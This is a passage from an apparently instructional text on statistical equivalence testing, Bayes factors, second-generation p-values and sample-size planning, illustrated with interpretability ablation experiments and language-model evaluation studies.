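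A band of this kind therefore tests whether an edit does more than any edit of the same size would. It does not show whether the effect is large enough to matter. A drop of 0.03 in the running example could exceed the drop from every random direction and still be trivial by the researcher's own standard. Conversely, a large drop can fall inside the band at a fragile layer. If the random drops there averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.20, the control band would reach 0.70 and would include a drop of 0.50, which lowers the odds of the correct verb from about 55 to 1 to about 33 to 1. Kocielnik and colleagues also repeated their analysis in raw log-odds, which helps readers judge the sizes of the effects, and found the same pattern.

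Kousar and Zia used random controls in two ways. One was in ablating blocks of MambaVision, which combines attention with Mamba, another mechanism for mixing information across an image. They replaced a block's output with an average, which perturbs the network's activations. As a control, they added the same perturbation with its channels shuffled, so that it had the same size and entered at the same place but no longer matched what the block had computed. They called the difference in accuracy between the two the content effect. A content effect near zero means that removing the block's output does no more harm than a scrambled change of equal size. The block may still be important, because both edits could reduce accuracy a lot.

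Kousar and Zia fixed their half-width of 0.10 points after a pilot and before the main runs, then used the spread of the shuffled controls to support it. Across ten shuffles of one block in the smallest model, the damage had a median standard deviation of 0.05 points. They conclude that a content effect below 0.10 is smaller than the typical difference between two equally valid shuffles. This overstates the difference, since two draws with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically differ by about 0.06. The comparison is also generous to the half-width because the spread describes single blocks, while the verdict is about an average over all the blocks, which ranged only from −0.049 to +0.014 across shuffles.

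The looseness did not affect the conclusion here, because the smallest model's 90% interval, −0.044 to +0.016, would also have fitted inside ±0.05. A half-width of 0.10 points is 50 of the 50,000 test images.

The choice of scale affected the conclusion more. Kousar and Zia note that a fixed number of points favours a model whose blocks do little damage when ablated, since a block that does 0.1 points of damage can hardly have a much larger content effect. They therefore also expressed content effects as a share of the damage. On that scale, MambaVision's content effects on accuracy looked comparable to those of Swin-T, an attention-only classifier with much larger effects in points. They set a limit of 0.5 for the share only after the first analysis, in response to review, and they tell readers to treat it as descriptive.

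### When the rule changes after the results

*PRISM* has a clearer case of a band chosen after the results were seen. Bonás and colleagues compared two ways of building a steering direction, one using labels from the model's own unsafe responses and the other using labels from a compressed copy of the model. Their planned tests did not detect a difference, and they claimed neither superiority nor equivalence. A reviewer then suggested a band of ±7 percentage points. The team applied it to the five comparisons with nonzero steering strength, using 98% intervals to allow for five claims, and all five intervals fell inside the band.

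The interval that reached furthest from zero ran from −5.47 to +1.75, so a band of ±5 points, the same number that the study used as its limit on lost accuracy, would have excluded one of the five intervals. A band of ±7 is also hard to defend for Ministral-3-8B, where steering changed the rate of unsafe calls by only about 6 or 7 points in total. With that band, the two methods would count as equivalent even if one worked and the other did nothing. Bonás and colleagues rightly report that the analysis is exploratory, that they had already inspected the outcomes, and that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that an independent party set the band, but a reviewer who proposes one after the results are known can't provide that independence.

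Yavuz had the opposite problem, a threshold that nothing reached. In a pilot, Yavuz ablated all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons and counted a subset as effective if ablating it removed at least 50% of the clean logit difference. Before collecting further data, Yavuz replaced this threshold with shares of the full group's own effect (30%, 50% and 70%), but still reports that no subset met the original one.

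The replacement rule changed the question as well as the number. In the later runs, ablating all 12 neurons lowered the clean logit difference by 27%, so half of the group's effect is only about 13.5% of the clean value. The full group always passes the second rule because it has 100% of its own effect, so "no subset" was a possible answer only under the first rule. At the 50% level, Yavuz found between 15 and 306 minimal effective sets per question, meaning sets that pass but have no smaller subset that passes. These counts help show how the effect is spread within the group, but they don't support the claim that the group accounts for half of the behaviour.

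A threshold can stay fixed while a change of method makes the test almost certain to pass, as happened with McCann's. The original plan predicted each component's patch effect by attribution patching, which extrapolates from the gradient at a single point. Across five training runs, the correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below the threshold of 0.99. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along the whole path from the average activation to the clean one. The correlations rose above 0.9995 because this method is mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the measured effect of replacing the activation with its average, apart from small numerical errors.

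McCann says that these passes are tautological and show only that the code is consistent. A more demanding version used one model to predict effects in another model from a different training run, and the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. The record for a band therefore has to specify how the researcher computes the outcome, as well as the number it must reach.

Some changes to the band are unavoidable, because pilots are meant to reveal problems with the plan. Campbell and Gustafson ask researchers who set a band after seeing results to admit the risk of bias and to justify the width by facts unrelated to those results. Interpretability researchers can usually also test the new band on new data, since prompts are easy to get. If the researcher in the running example decides after 400 prompts that her band should be ±0.30, she can record the new width and her reason for it, report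 the result under the original band of ±0.20, and test the new band on prompts she hasn't used. The usual error rate then holds for the new data. She may still have chosen 0.30 because the first estimate suggested it would work, so a reader should check her reason too.

### The objection that any width is arbitrary

A critic can still call 0.20 arbitrary. The 5% significance level is open to the same objection, yet researchers are still expected to set it before seeing the p-value. Setting a number early keeps the results from influencing it, but doesn't make it a good number. Researchers can deal with the remaining doubt in three ways.

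Researchers can justify the width in raw units, so that readers can judge it for themselves. In the running example, a reader can convert 0.20 logits into a change in odds and decide whether that is small. Campbell and Gustafson suggest standardised effects where the raw units mean little, and would like journals to consider default bands. One candidate is 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists widely regard as a small effect. The drops in the running example have a standard deviation of 1.0, so this default happens to give the same half-width of 0.20 logits. But if the researcher wrote a more varied set of prompts and the standard deviation doubled, the default half-width would grow to 0.40 logits, although a given drop would matter just as much. Raw units are the better choice for the logit difference because it has a direct meaning in odds.

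Researchers can also show how the verdict changes with the width. Campbell and Gustafson mention a trial of two anaesthetics in which the researchers conceded that their limit might seem generous, but added that a limit as low as 1.5% would have led to the same conclusion. With 10,000 prompts, the researcher in the running example could say that the effect is negligible for any half-width above 0.05, so a reader who would have chosen 0.10 would reach the same verdict. With 100 prompts, she would need a half-width above 0.35, which few people who care about agreement would accept. The official verdict still uses her original 0.20, but readers can see from the other widths how much it depends on that choice.

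The third option is to report the tightest band that would contain the interval, as researchers studying introspection in language models have done. This is the band from Campbell and Gustafson's extreme case, used honestly. They cite a statistician, Meyners, who considers it more informative than the confidence interval in some cases. For the invented experiment, it is about ±0.35 with 100 prompts and ±0.05 with 10,000. Because the band fits the data by construction, it can't serve as a test, and a repeat of the study would exceed it about half the time. Readers also have to decide for themselves whether a drop of 0.05 or 0.35 would matter.

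## Reading the confidence interval against the band

With the band's half-width fixed at 0.20, the researcher can run her prompts and compare the confidence interval for the average drop with the band. Under interval inclusion, she calls the effect negligible only if the whole interval lies inside the band. This rule gives the same answer as a pair of significance tests, and those tests determine how wide the interval should be.

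### The two one-sided tests

An ablation can matter by lowering the logit difference or by raising it, so an equivalence test has two null hypotheses. If μ is the true average drop, they are

lower null: μ ≤ −Δ

upper null: μ ≥ Δ

Under either one, the effect is large enough to matter. The burden of proof therefore falls on the researcher who wants to call the effect negligible, and she has to reject both nulls to do so. For an estimated drop m with standard error s, the two statistics are

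z_lower = (m + Δ)/s

z_upper = (m − Δ)/s

Each is the distance from one edge of the band to the estimate, counted in standard errors. If Δ were zero, both would reduce to m/s, the statistic for a test of zero. At the 5% level, the researcher rejects the lower null if z_lower is above 1.645 and the upper null if z_upper is below −1.645. (With few observations, she would take slightly larger cut-offs from the t distribution.) Multiplying by s and rearranging gives

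m − 1.645s > −Δ and m + 1.645s < Δ

The left-hand sides are the ends of an interval that extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate. A normal distribution has 5% of its area beyond 1.645 standard errors on each side, so this is the 90% confidence interval. Both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when this interval lies inside the band.

Suppose 400 prompts give an average drop of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.05. Then z_lower is 4.8 and z_upper is −3.2, with p-values of about 0.0000008 and 0.0007. Researchers usually report only the larger p-value, because if it is below 0.05, the other is too. The method comes from drug research. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Schuirmann set it out there as two one-sided tests in 1987.

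### The 90% interval or the 95% interval

The researcher doesn't need to correct for running two tests at 5% each. Their error rates don't add up to 10%, because the true drop can't be both below −0.20 and above 0.20. If it is 0.20 or more, she can call it negligible only by wrongly rejecting the upper null, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Requiring the 95% interval to fit inside the band means running each test at 2.5%, with a cut-off of 1.96. This stricter requirement would have changed the result of the textbook's mood study. With 200 people per group, the 90% interval only just fitted inside the half-point limit, and the larger of the two p-values was 0.048. The 95% interval would have reached about −0.53, outside the limit.

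The case for the 95% interval comes from minimum-effect tests. A result passes such a test if its interval lies entirely above or entirely below the band, so the error rates for the two sides can add up. If the band is very narrow compared with the standard error, a 90% interval for a negligible effect will fall entirely above the band nearly 5% of the time and entirely below it nearly 5% of the time, so almost 10% of such results would wrongly count as large enough to matter. With 95% intervals, this error rate is at most 5%.

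The difference is slight in the running example with 400 prompts, because the edges of the band are eight standard errors apart. An effect near one edge will almost never produce an interval beyond the other. Still, a single 95% interval lets the researcher judge whether the drop is nonzero, negligible or large enough to matter, with an error rate of at most 5% for each claim, though she needs more data to call an effect negligible. She uses 95% because her written record specifies it.

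Testing several claims requires wider intervals. If each one-sided test runs at α%, the matching interval has a level of (100 − 2α)%. Bonás and colleagues made five claims about their steering directions, so they split a 5% error rate into 1% for each test and used 98% intervals.

### Six possible results

The table shows six results the invented experiment could have given, each judged against the band of ±0.20. The standard errors of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 correspond to 10,000, 400 and 100 prompts. The verdict against zero comes from the usual two-sided test at 5%.

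| Average drop | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Against zero | Against the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.014 to 0.046 | 0.010 to 0.050 | Nonzero | Negligible |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.042 to 0.122 | −0.058 to 0.138 | Undecided | Negligible |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.044 to 0.284 | −0.076 to 0.316 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.168 to 0.332 | 0.152 to 0.348 | Nonzero | Undecided |
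| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.318 to 0.482 | 0.302 to 0.498 | Nonzero | Large enough to matter |
| 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.028 to 0.192 | 0.012 to 0.208 | Nonzero | Negligible at 90%, undecided at 95% |

The drop of 0.03 is again nonzero but negligible, and we can conclude little from it about grammatical number unless the experiment could have detected a larger effect.

For the drop of 0.25, the minimum-effect test gives a test statistic of (0.25 − 0.20)/0.05 = 1 and a one-sided p-value of 0.16. The ablation had an effect, but the researcher can't yet say whether it was large enough to matter. For the drop of 0.40, the same calculation gives a statistic of 4 and a p-value of about 0.00003.

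More prompts would usually settle the undecided cases, unless the true drop is very close to 0.20. As *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* points out, if the true effect lies exactly on the edge of the band, a significant result from either an equivalence test or a minimum-effect test would be an error.

### Three ways to misread the interval

A researcher who looked only at the estimate would call the drop of 0.12 negligible because it is less than 0.20. But the 95% interval extends to 0.316, so drops well above 0.20 also fit the data. If the true drop were exactly 0.20, about half of all estimates would fall below it, and this shortcut would give the wrong verdict about half the time, however many prompts she ran. The shortcut is just as unreliable for estimates above 0.20. An estimate of 0.25 lies outside the band, but its interval extends down to 0.152, so drops inside the band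 also fit the data.

Overlap between the interval and the band means only that the data haven't ruled out small effects, so overlap alone doesn't support a negligible effect either. An imprecise experiment makes overlap very likely. With 10 prompts, the standard error is about 0.32 and the 95% interval is about 1.24 long, three times the width of the band. Even if the true drop were 0.40, the interval would overlap the band about nine times in ten.

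The third mistake is to assume that an interval lies inside the band because it includes zero. This is another way of reading "not significant" as "no effect". In the table, the interval for 0.12 includes zero but extends beyond the band.

Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, showed how much checking the interval against a band can change the conclusions of a large project that repeated cancer-biology experiments, including 15 effects that the original researchers had treated as absent. The project counted a repeat of one of these as successful if neither study found a significant effect, and 11 of the 15 passed. Pawel and colleagues instead required the 90% intervals from both studies to fit inside a band of ±0.74 standard deviations, and only 4 passed. In one of the project's 11 successes, both estimates lay outside that band, but the samples were too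 small for either to be significant.

They chose the band after the results were known, which is a weakness, but they also tried other widths. Fewer than half of the pairs passed at any half-width up to 1 standard deviation, and for 11 to pass, the half-width would have had to exceed 2 standard deviations. Under the project's criterion, researchers could nearly always "succeed" by running a very small repeat.

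The shortcut is safe when the confidence interval is shorter than the band's half-width, because an interval that includes zero then can't reach either edge of the band. With 400 prompts, the 95% interval is 0.196 long, so it lies inside ±0.20 whenever it includes zero.

This is related to an older rule from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues (2023) discuss in *REACT to NHST*. Neyman accepted a non-significant result as support for the null hypothesis if the test had at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect that mattered. For a two-sided test at 5%, the band's half-width must then be at least 1.96 + 1.645 = 3.605 standard errors. A non-significant estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so it is at least 1.645 standard errors from either edge of the band. The 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, therefore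 fits inside the band. The rule works, but Izbicki and colleagues note that researchers often focus on the p-value and overlook power.

### A rule that covers every interval

Izbicki and colleagues propose the same three-way rule that the researcher wrote down, but call an undecided result "agnostic". They illustrate it with cognitive test scores from healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease. They started with two people per group, then added one person at a time and recalculated the intervals. All three comparisons were undecided at first. With more data, the interval for the difference between healthy people and Alzheimer's patients fell outside the band, and the interval for the difference between healthy people and those with mild impairment fell inside it. The comparison between the two patient groups stayed undecided.

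This rule is complete because any interval neither wholly inside nor wholly outside the band counts as undecided. Xu and Chen (2026) describe an incomplete plan in *What Does a Harness Repair?*. A harness is everything around a fixed model that affects its score, such as the prompt, the token limit and the code that reads its answers. Xu and Chen put known defects into an evaluation and checked whether the resulting distortion in accuracy recurred when they repeated the evaluation on new data. To confirm a defect, the distortions in the first run and the repeat both had to lie wholly outside ±0.05 with the same sign, and the difference between them had to lie wholly inside ±0.05.

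Under the plan, the repeat would fail if its interval lay "wholly on the other side of its boundary". The plan listed two ways this could happen, with the interval either inside the band or beyond the opposite edge. It left out an interval partly inside the band and partly beyond the opposite edge.

One result fell into this gap. A skewed split of the data had produced a distortion of −0.001 for the model SmolLM3-3B, so the repeat had to show a distortion below −0.05. Its interval ran from −0.048 to 0.063, entirely above −0.05, so the defect failed under the general rule. But the interval matched neither of the two listed cases, so the verdict would have been inconclusive on those alone. The general rule gives 4 failures and 5 inconclusive results overall, while the listed cases alone give 3 and 6. Xu and Chen decided after seeing the results that the general rule governed, but their frozen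 analysis code already followed it, so no reported verdict changed.

Even under the general rule, this failure depends on the sign of a tiny number, −0.001, which set the required direction. If the first distortion had been +0.001, the repeat would have had to lie above 0.05, and the same interval would have crossed that edge. Xu and Chen treat "fails" as a descriptive label and control the error rate only for claims that hold. Researchers can find such gaps in their rule before collecting data by applying it to a few invented intervals, including ones that cross one or both edges.

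Some questions need only one edge of the band. Xu and Chen wanted to know whether a model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off was more than 5 percentage points less accurate than one with a more elaborate set-up. Higher accuracy with reasoning off would not have been a problem, so they tested only against the lower edge, −5 points, in what statisticians call a non-inferiority test. On a set of mathematics problems, SmolLM3-3B scored 8.9 points lower with reasoning off, and the interval for the difference, −12.9 to −5.3 points, was entirely below that edge, though only narrowly.

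Xu and Chen also compared each of two harnesses for a larger model with a strategy of always giving the same answer. The differences in accuracy had intervals of −0.016 to 0.017 and −0.009 to 0.020. Both include zero and would fit inside ±0.05, but Xu and Chen hadn't set a band for this comparison. They wrote that the intervals did not show equality, because an advantage of about two points was still possible.

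### A comparison of probes across ten models

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) includes an equivalence test. Carmichael trained linear probes to predict a model's loss on each token from its activations, and used a correlation to measure how much the probes revealed beyond the model's own confidence. The correlation was at least 0.208 in most models of the Pythia family but only about 0.10 in three. Because a linear probe might miss a more complicated signal, Carmichael compared it with a small neural network trained on the same activations.

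For each of ten models, Carmichael averaged the difference between the two probes' scores over several training seeds. The estimate was the mean of the ten averages, and the standard error was their standard deviation divided by √10. The unit of analysis was the model, so extra seeds did not count as extra observations. With ten observations, the cut-off from the t distribution is 1.833, compared with 1.645 from the normal distribution. The two null hypotheses were that the true average difference was −0.03 or less and that it was 0.03 or more. Carmichael rejected both and reported that the probes were equivalent.

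Switching among a model's three best layers changed its score by less than 0.015, so the band's half-width was set at twice that limit, or 0.03. This half-width is less than a third of the gap of about 0.10 between the weakest healthy Pythia model and the models where the signal had collapsed, so a difference inside the band could not explain the collapse.

The equivalence verdict applies only to the average across models, and only to probes trained with matched settings. When Carmichael tuned the neural network's settings, the network beat the linear probe by more than 0.03 in 8 of 11 comparisons across ten models, one of which was tested at two layers. If we use that model's first layer, the average gain is 0.038, and the same calculation gives a 90% interval of about 0.028 to 0.048. This interval crosses the edge of the band, so the verdict doesn't extend to tuned probes.

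Carmichael's main argument still holds, because tuning never raised a collapsed model above 0.172, and the study's floor for a healthy signal is 0.21. But the separation is less clear than it looks from those two numbers, because one model that counted as healthy scored only 0.174 with the linear probe on its test data.

### The region of practical equivalence

Bayesian researchers call the same band the "region of practical equivalence". They start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible effects before seeing the data, and update it with the data to get a posterior. They then find the highest-density interval, the narrowest range that holds a chosen share of the posterior probability, and check whether it lies inside the band. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, this gives the same result as an equivalence test if the prior is flat and the highest-density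 interval has the same level as the test's confidence interval.

An informative prior can change the verdict. Suppose the researcher in the running example expects a drop near zero and chooses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10, which carries as much weight as 100 extra prompts with an average drop of zero. If her 100 real prompts give a drop of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.10, the posterior has mean 0.06 and standard deviation 0.071. The 95% highest-density interval runs from −0.079 to 0.199, just inside the band, whereas the equivalence test was undecided. This is a sensible use of what she knows if earlier experiments justify the prior, but otherwise the verdict comes from her expectations.

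The level of the interval is less clear-cut than in an equivalence test, where the chosen error rate determines it. The textbook quotes one Bayesian author who recommends 67%, 89% and 97% because they are prime numbers. It argues that researchers who want to make claims from these intervals should work out how often those claims would be wrong. The alternative is to publish the whole posterior and make no claim.

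### The second-generation p-value

Blume and colleagues, whose blood-pressure band appeared earlier, replace the verdict with a proportion. Their second-generation p-value is

(length of overlap / length of interval) × max(length of interval / (2 × width of band), 1)

The interval is usually the 95% confidence interval, and the first factor is the share of it that lies inside the band. For a drop of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.10, the interval is 0.392 long and 0.276 of that length lies inside the band, so the share is 0.70. A share of 0.70 does not mean that the effect has a 70% probability of being negligible.

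The second factor changes the value only when the interval is more than twice as wide as the band. With 10 prompts and an estimate of 0.12, the interval would contain the whole band, but the band would fill only 32% of it. The data would provide almost no evidence either way, yet a value of 0.32 could suggest an effect that matters. The second factor raises the value to 0.5, which Blume and colleagues treat as strictly inconclusive.

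A second-generation p-value of 1 means the 95% interval lies entirely inside the band, and a value of 0 means it lies entirely outside. At these extremes, the second-generation p-value leads to the same conclusion as the researcher's own rule. It can differ from a 5% equivalence test because that test uses the 90% interval. For example, the drop of 0.11 passes the equivalence test but has a second-generation p-value of 0.96.

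The proportion distinguishes between undecided results, though not always well. Two of Blume and colleagues' invented blood-pressure studies have the same value, 0.5, although one has an imprecise estimate at the centre of the band and the other has a more precise estimate exactly on its edge. A reader would need the intervals to tell them apart.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor for zero divides the probability of the data if the effect is exactly zero by their probability if the effect is drawn from a prior. A value of 5 means that the data are five times as probable under zero. By convention, researchers call values above 3 substantial evidence and values above 10 strong evidence. For an estimate m, a standard error s and a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation g, Pawel and colleagues give a formula that reduces to

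√(1 + g²/s²) × exp(−½[m²/s² − m²/(s² + g²)])

Their default prior has the same spread as an estimate from a single observation. In the running example, this makes g equal to 1.0, the standard deviation across prompts. For a drop of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.10, the square root is 10.05 and the exponential is 0.49, so the Bayes factor is 4.9. The next table compares the three methods on the six results.

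| Average drop (standard error) | Larger equivalence p-value | Second-generation p-value | Bayes factor for zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (0.01) | Below 0.0001 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.04 (0.05) | 0.0007 | 1 | 14.6 |
| 0.12 (0.10) | 0.21 | 0.70 | 4.9 |
| 0.25 (0.05) | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.00008 |
| 0.40 (0.05) | Above 0.999 | 0 | Below 0.0001 |
| 0.11 (0.05) | 0.036 | 0.96 | 1.8 |

The drop of 0.03 is clearly negligible by the equivalence test, but its Bayes factor gives almost no evidence for or against a zero effect. For the drop of 0.12, the equivalence test is inconclusive, and the Bayes factor counts as substantial evidence for a zero effect.

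The methods disagree because the Bayes factor compares an effect of exactly zero with the prior and doesn't use the band. A prior with a standard deviation of 1.0 allows for very large drops, and an estimate of 0.12 fits zero better than it fits most of them, but that doesn't rule out a drop of 0.25. Narrowing the prior's standard deviation to 0.20 lowers the Bayes factor from 4.9 to 1.3 for the drop of 0.12, and from 1.1 to 0.22 for the drop of 0.03. A Bayes factor of 0.22 favours a real effect by more than 4 to 1.

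The cancer-biology experiments produced the same kind of disagreement. Pawel and colleagues required a Bayes factor above 3 in both the original study and the repeat, and only 1 of the 15 pairs passed, with Bayes factors of 5 and 4.1. That pair narrowly missed the equivalence criterion, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, so no pair met both criteria. For three effects from another paper, with samples of 514 and 1,153, the data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with effects inside the band.

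Pawel and colleagues also analysed four pairs of studies from psychology and philosophy, using a band of ±0.2 on a transformed correlation scale. In three pairs, the Bayes factors supported zero, but the confidence intervals were too wide to fit inside the band. In the fourth, both intervals fitted inside the band, but the Bayes factor for the repeat study did not support zero. Part of the support for zero in the first three pairs probably came from the prior, which had a standard deviation of 2 on the transformed scale and so put about a third of its weight on correlations stronger than 0.96. Almost any real study would make correlations that strong look implausible.

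Pawel and colleagues recommend reporting both the band and a Bayes factor, since they address different questions. The band is more relevant for most ablations. A Bayes factor is more useful when a theory predicts an effect of exactly zero, provided the researcher can defend the prior.

### Whether verdicts discard information

Critics of these methods point out that a word such as "negligible" or "undecided" leaves out most of the result. The drops of 0.12 and 0.25 were both undecided against the band, but they differ in size and precision, so a researcher would expect different results from a larger experiment in each case. Pawel and colleagues add that equivalence p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are nearly the same evidence, even though only one is below 0.05. They advise against reducing such numbers to success or failure for a single pair of studies.

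Publishing only the verdict also has a practical drawback, because readers can't combine the results of several experiments. Suppose four teams each run 100 different prompts and each find an average drop of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.10. Each team's 95% interval runs from −0.116 to 0.276, so every team is undecided. If they publish their numbers, a reader can pool them to get an average drop of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% interval then runs from −0.018 to 0.178, which is inside the band.

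But researchers still have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to leave a direction out of an account of verb agreement or count a replication as successful. If they publish only the interval, they may make these decisions by a rule chosen after seeing the result. A rule fixed in advance has a known error rate. Pawel and colleagues accept that thresholds may be necessary when calculating a success rate across many studies, and they suggest calculating it at several thresholds.

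The simplest answer is to publish the verdict with the estimate, standard error, interval and band. Researchers can also plot the larger equivalence p-value against the band's half-width, an idea that Pawel and colleagues trace to Hauck and Anderson in 1986. For the drop of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.05, the p-value is 0.036 at a half-width of 0.20. It falls below 0.025, the threshold that corresponds to the 95% interval, once the half-width passes 0.208. Readers can then see that a slightly wider band would have changed the researcher's "undecided" verdict.

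## Planning enough independent data to fit inside the band

An undecided verdict often means only that the interval was too wide. Researchers can calculate in advance how many prompts would make it narrow enough. The calculation is short, but it gives the number of independent observations needed, and a spreadsheet of prompts may contain far fewer of those than rows.

### Sample size for an equivalence test

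Suppose that ablating the direction has no average effect at all. The estimate will still scatter around zero with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation across n prompts. To pass an equivalence test at level α, the estimate must lie at least z(1 − α) standard errors inside both edges of the band, where z(p) is the point below which a normal distribution has a share p of its area. For a power of 1 − β, the estimate may fail with probability β, which divides equally between the two edges. The required number of prompts is therefore

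n = ([z(1 − α) + z(1 − β/2)] × σ / Δ)²

At α = 0.05 and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. With σ = 1.0 and Δ = 0.20, this gives (2.926 × 1.0 / 0.20)² = 214.1, so the researcher needs 215 prompts. She specified the 95% interval in her written record, so 1.96 replaces 1.645 and she needs 263 prompts instead.

| Half-width | True drop | Prompts needed, 90% interval | Prompts needed, 95% interval |
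|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 215 | 263 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 857 | 1,051 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 3,426 | 4,203 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 280 | 352 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 619 | 785 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 2,474 | 3,140 |

Halving the half-width requires four times as many prompts. A true drop near an edge of the band increases the number just as much, because the interval has to fit into the remaining distance. If the true drop is exactly 0.20, no sample is large enough.

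Researchers commonly plan for a true effect of zero, but *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* warns against this when they have reason to expect a small effect. In its example, which has two groups and a band of ±0.5 standard deviations, 90% power requires 88 people per group if the true difference is zero and 109 if it is 0.1. Ablations often have small effects, so the researcher would be wiser to plan for a drop of 0.05 than for no drop.

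With fewer than 97 prompts, the test has no power, because a 95% interval can't fit inside ±0.20 even if the estimate is exactly zero. With 100 prompts and a true drop of zero, the interval fits about 3% of the time.

### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design would distinguish from zero with a stated probability, usually 80%. At 80%, it equals 2.80 standard errors, by the same calculation that gave 78,400 prompts for a drop of 0.01. With 400 prompts the standard error is 0.05, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.14.

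An estimate can be smaller than the minimum detectable effect and still be significant. The average drop of 0.11 was significant with 400 prompts, because significance starts at 1.96 standard errors, or 0.098. MDRC, an American social-policy research organisation, gives a rule of thumb in *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*: an estimate about 70% as large as the minimum detectable effect is significant.

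The minimum detectable effect depends on the number of prompts, their spread and the test, so it describes the design. Comparing it with the estimate afterwards adds nothing, because the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors and the estimate divided by it is the test statistic divided by 2.80. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit R code, notes that the comparison restates the p-value. It reports a minimum detectable effect of 34.9 percentage points for one model and concludes that an effect of 27.6 points could be neither shown nor ruled out. That is slightly too pessimistic, since the design would detect a true effect of 27.6 points about 60% of the time before any correction for multiple tests.

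The minimum detectable effect also cannot replace the confidence interval. With 215 prompts, it is 0.19, just below the band's half-width of 0.20, but a non-significant result would still not establish that the effect is negligible. For example, an average drop of 0.13 would have a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.264, which includes zero but extends beyond the band. MDRC recommends reporting both the minimum detectable effect, to show what the study could detect, and the interval, to show what it found.

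### What a deterministic model leaves to chance

Because the model is deterministic, the standard error reflects only the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes a similar view of benchmark questions, treating them as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The variance of an average over n questions is then

(variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

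The variance within a question comes from random sampling of the model's words, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. In an example of Miller's where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the overall average by a third. Unlimited answers would cut it by two-thirds. Reading the model's probabilities or logits directly removes the within-question variance entirely.

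The running example uses logits, so repeating a prompt doesn't help. If the researcher ran her 400 prompts twice and counted them as 800, her standard error would fall from 0.050 to 0.035 although she had learned nothing new from the second run.

The larger population is hypothetical, and a critic can fairly object that the prompts are not a random sample from it, because the researcher wrote them herself. The interval applies only to the kind of sentence she might have written. But she still needs the interval unless she cares only about these 400 prompts, whose average drop is known exactly.

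*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows this reasoning strictly and gives no prompt-sampling interval for a condition with only one distinct pair of matched inputs. It repeats its random interventions 12 times and treats the spread across repetitions as simulation error, since the repetitions add no new inputs. Its intervals also treat the selected attention heads as fixed, so they don't account for the chance that other data would have selected different heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines several such sources of variation in circuit searches by resampling the data, paraphrasing the prompts and changing how the corrupted input is made.

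### Paraphrases of one template

Researchers often produce prompts by rewording a small set of templates. Paraphrases of one template tend to give similar drops, so each adds less information than a new template would. If each template has m paraphrases and their drops have a within-template correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten paraphrases per template and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The researcher then needs 215 × 3.7 ≈ 796 prompts, or 80 templates. For the 95% interval, she needs 98 templates.

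Ignoring the templates can change the conclusion. Suppose her 400 prompts had come from 40 templates. They would provide about as much information as 108 independent prompts, and the standard error would be 0.096 instead of 0.05. The average drop of 0.04, which had counted as negligible, would then have a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.23, so the result would be undecided.

Adding paraphrases reduces the standard error, but with only 20 templates it can't fall below 0.12, however many she adds. The resulting interval of ±0.24 is too wide to fit inside the band, so she would have to write more templates.

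These figures are realistic for language-model data. Miller found that allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.88, a design effect of about 3.5, on a benchmark that repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages. On a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias language models' judgements, has 8,387 scores from 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within items is only 0.066, but the scores carry only as much information as roughly 870 independent ones.

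Power calculations can make the same mistake. In the R-code study, a calculation based on the pilot gave 55 pairs of results per model as enough to detect a difference in score. The researchers planned 72 pairs, from two runs of each of 36 tasks. The paper acknowledges that its power depends on the 36 tasks, a number that did not come from any calculation.

The simplest remedy is to average the drops within each template and treat the averages as the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* similarly averages repeated generations within each prompt, and its conclusion depended on the unit of analysis. Another option is a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole templates at random with replacement and recalculates the average, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

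In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) drew templates first and then prompts within them. They studied an early stage of training at which models choose the wrong name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Replacing the outputs of selected attention heads with averages improved the logit difference by 0.18 to 0.80 across all four models, and every interval that accounted for variation between templates was above zero. On a stricter measure that also included an unrelated name, only two of the four intervals were above zero.

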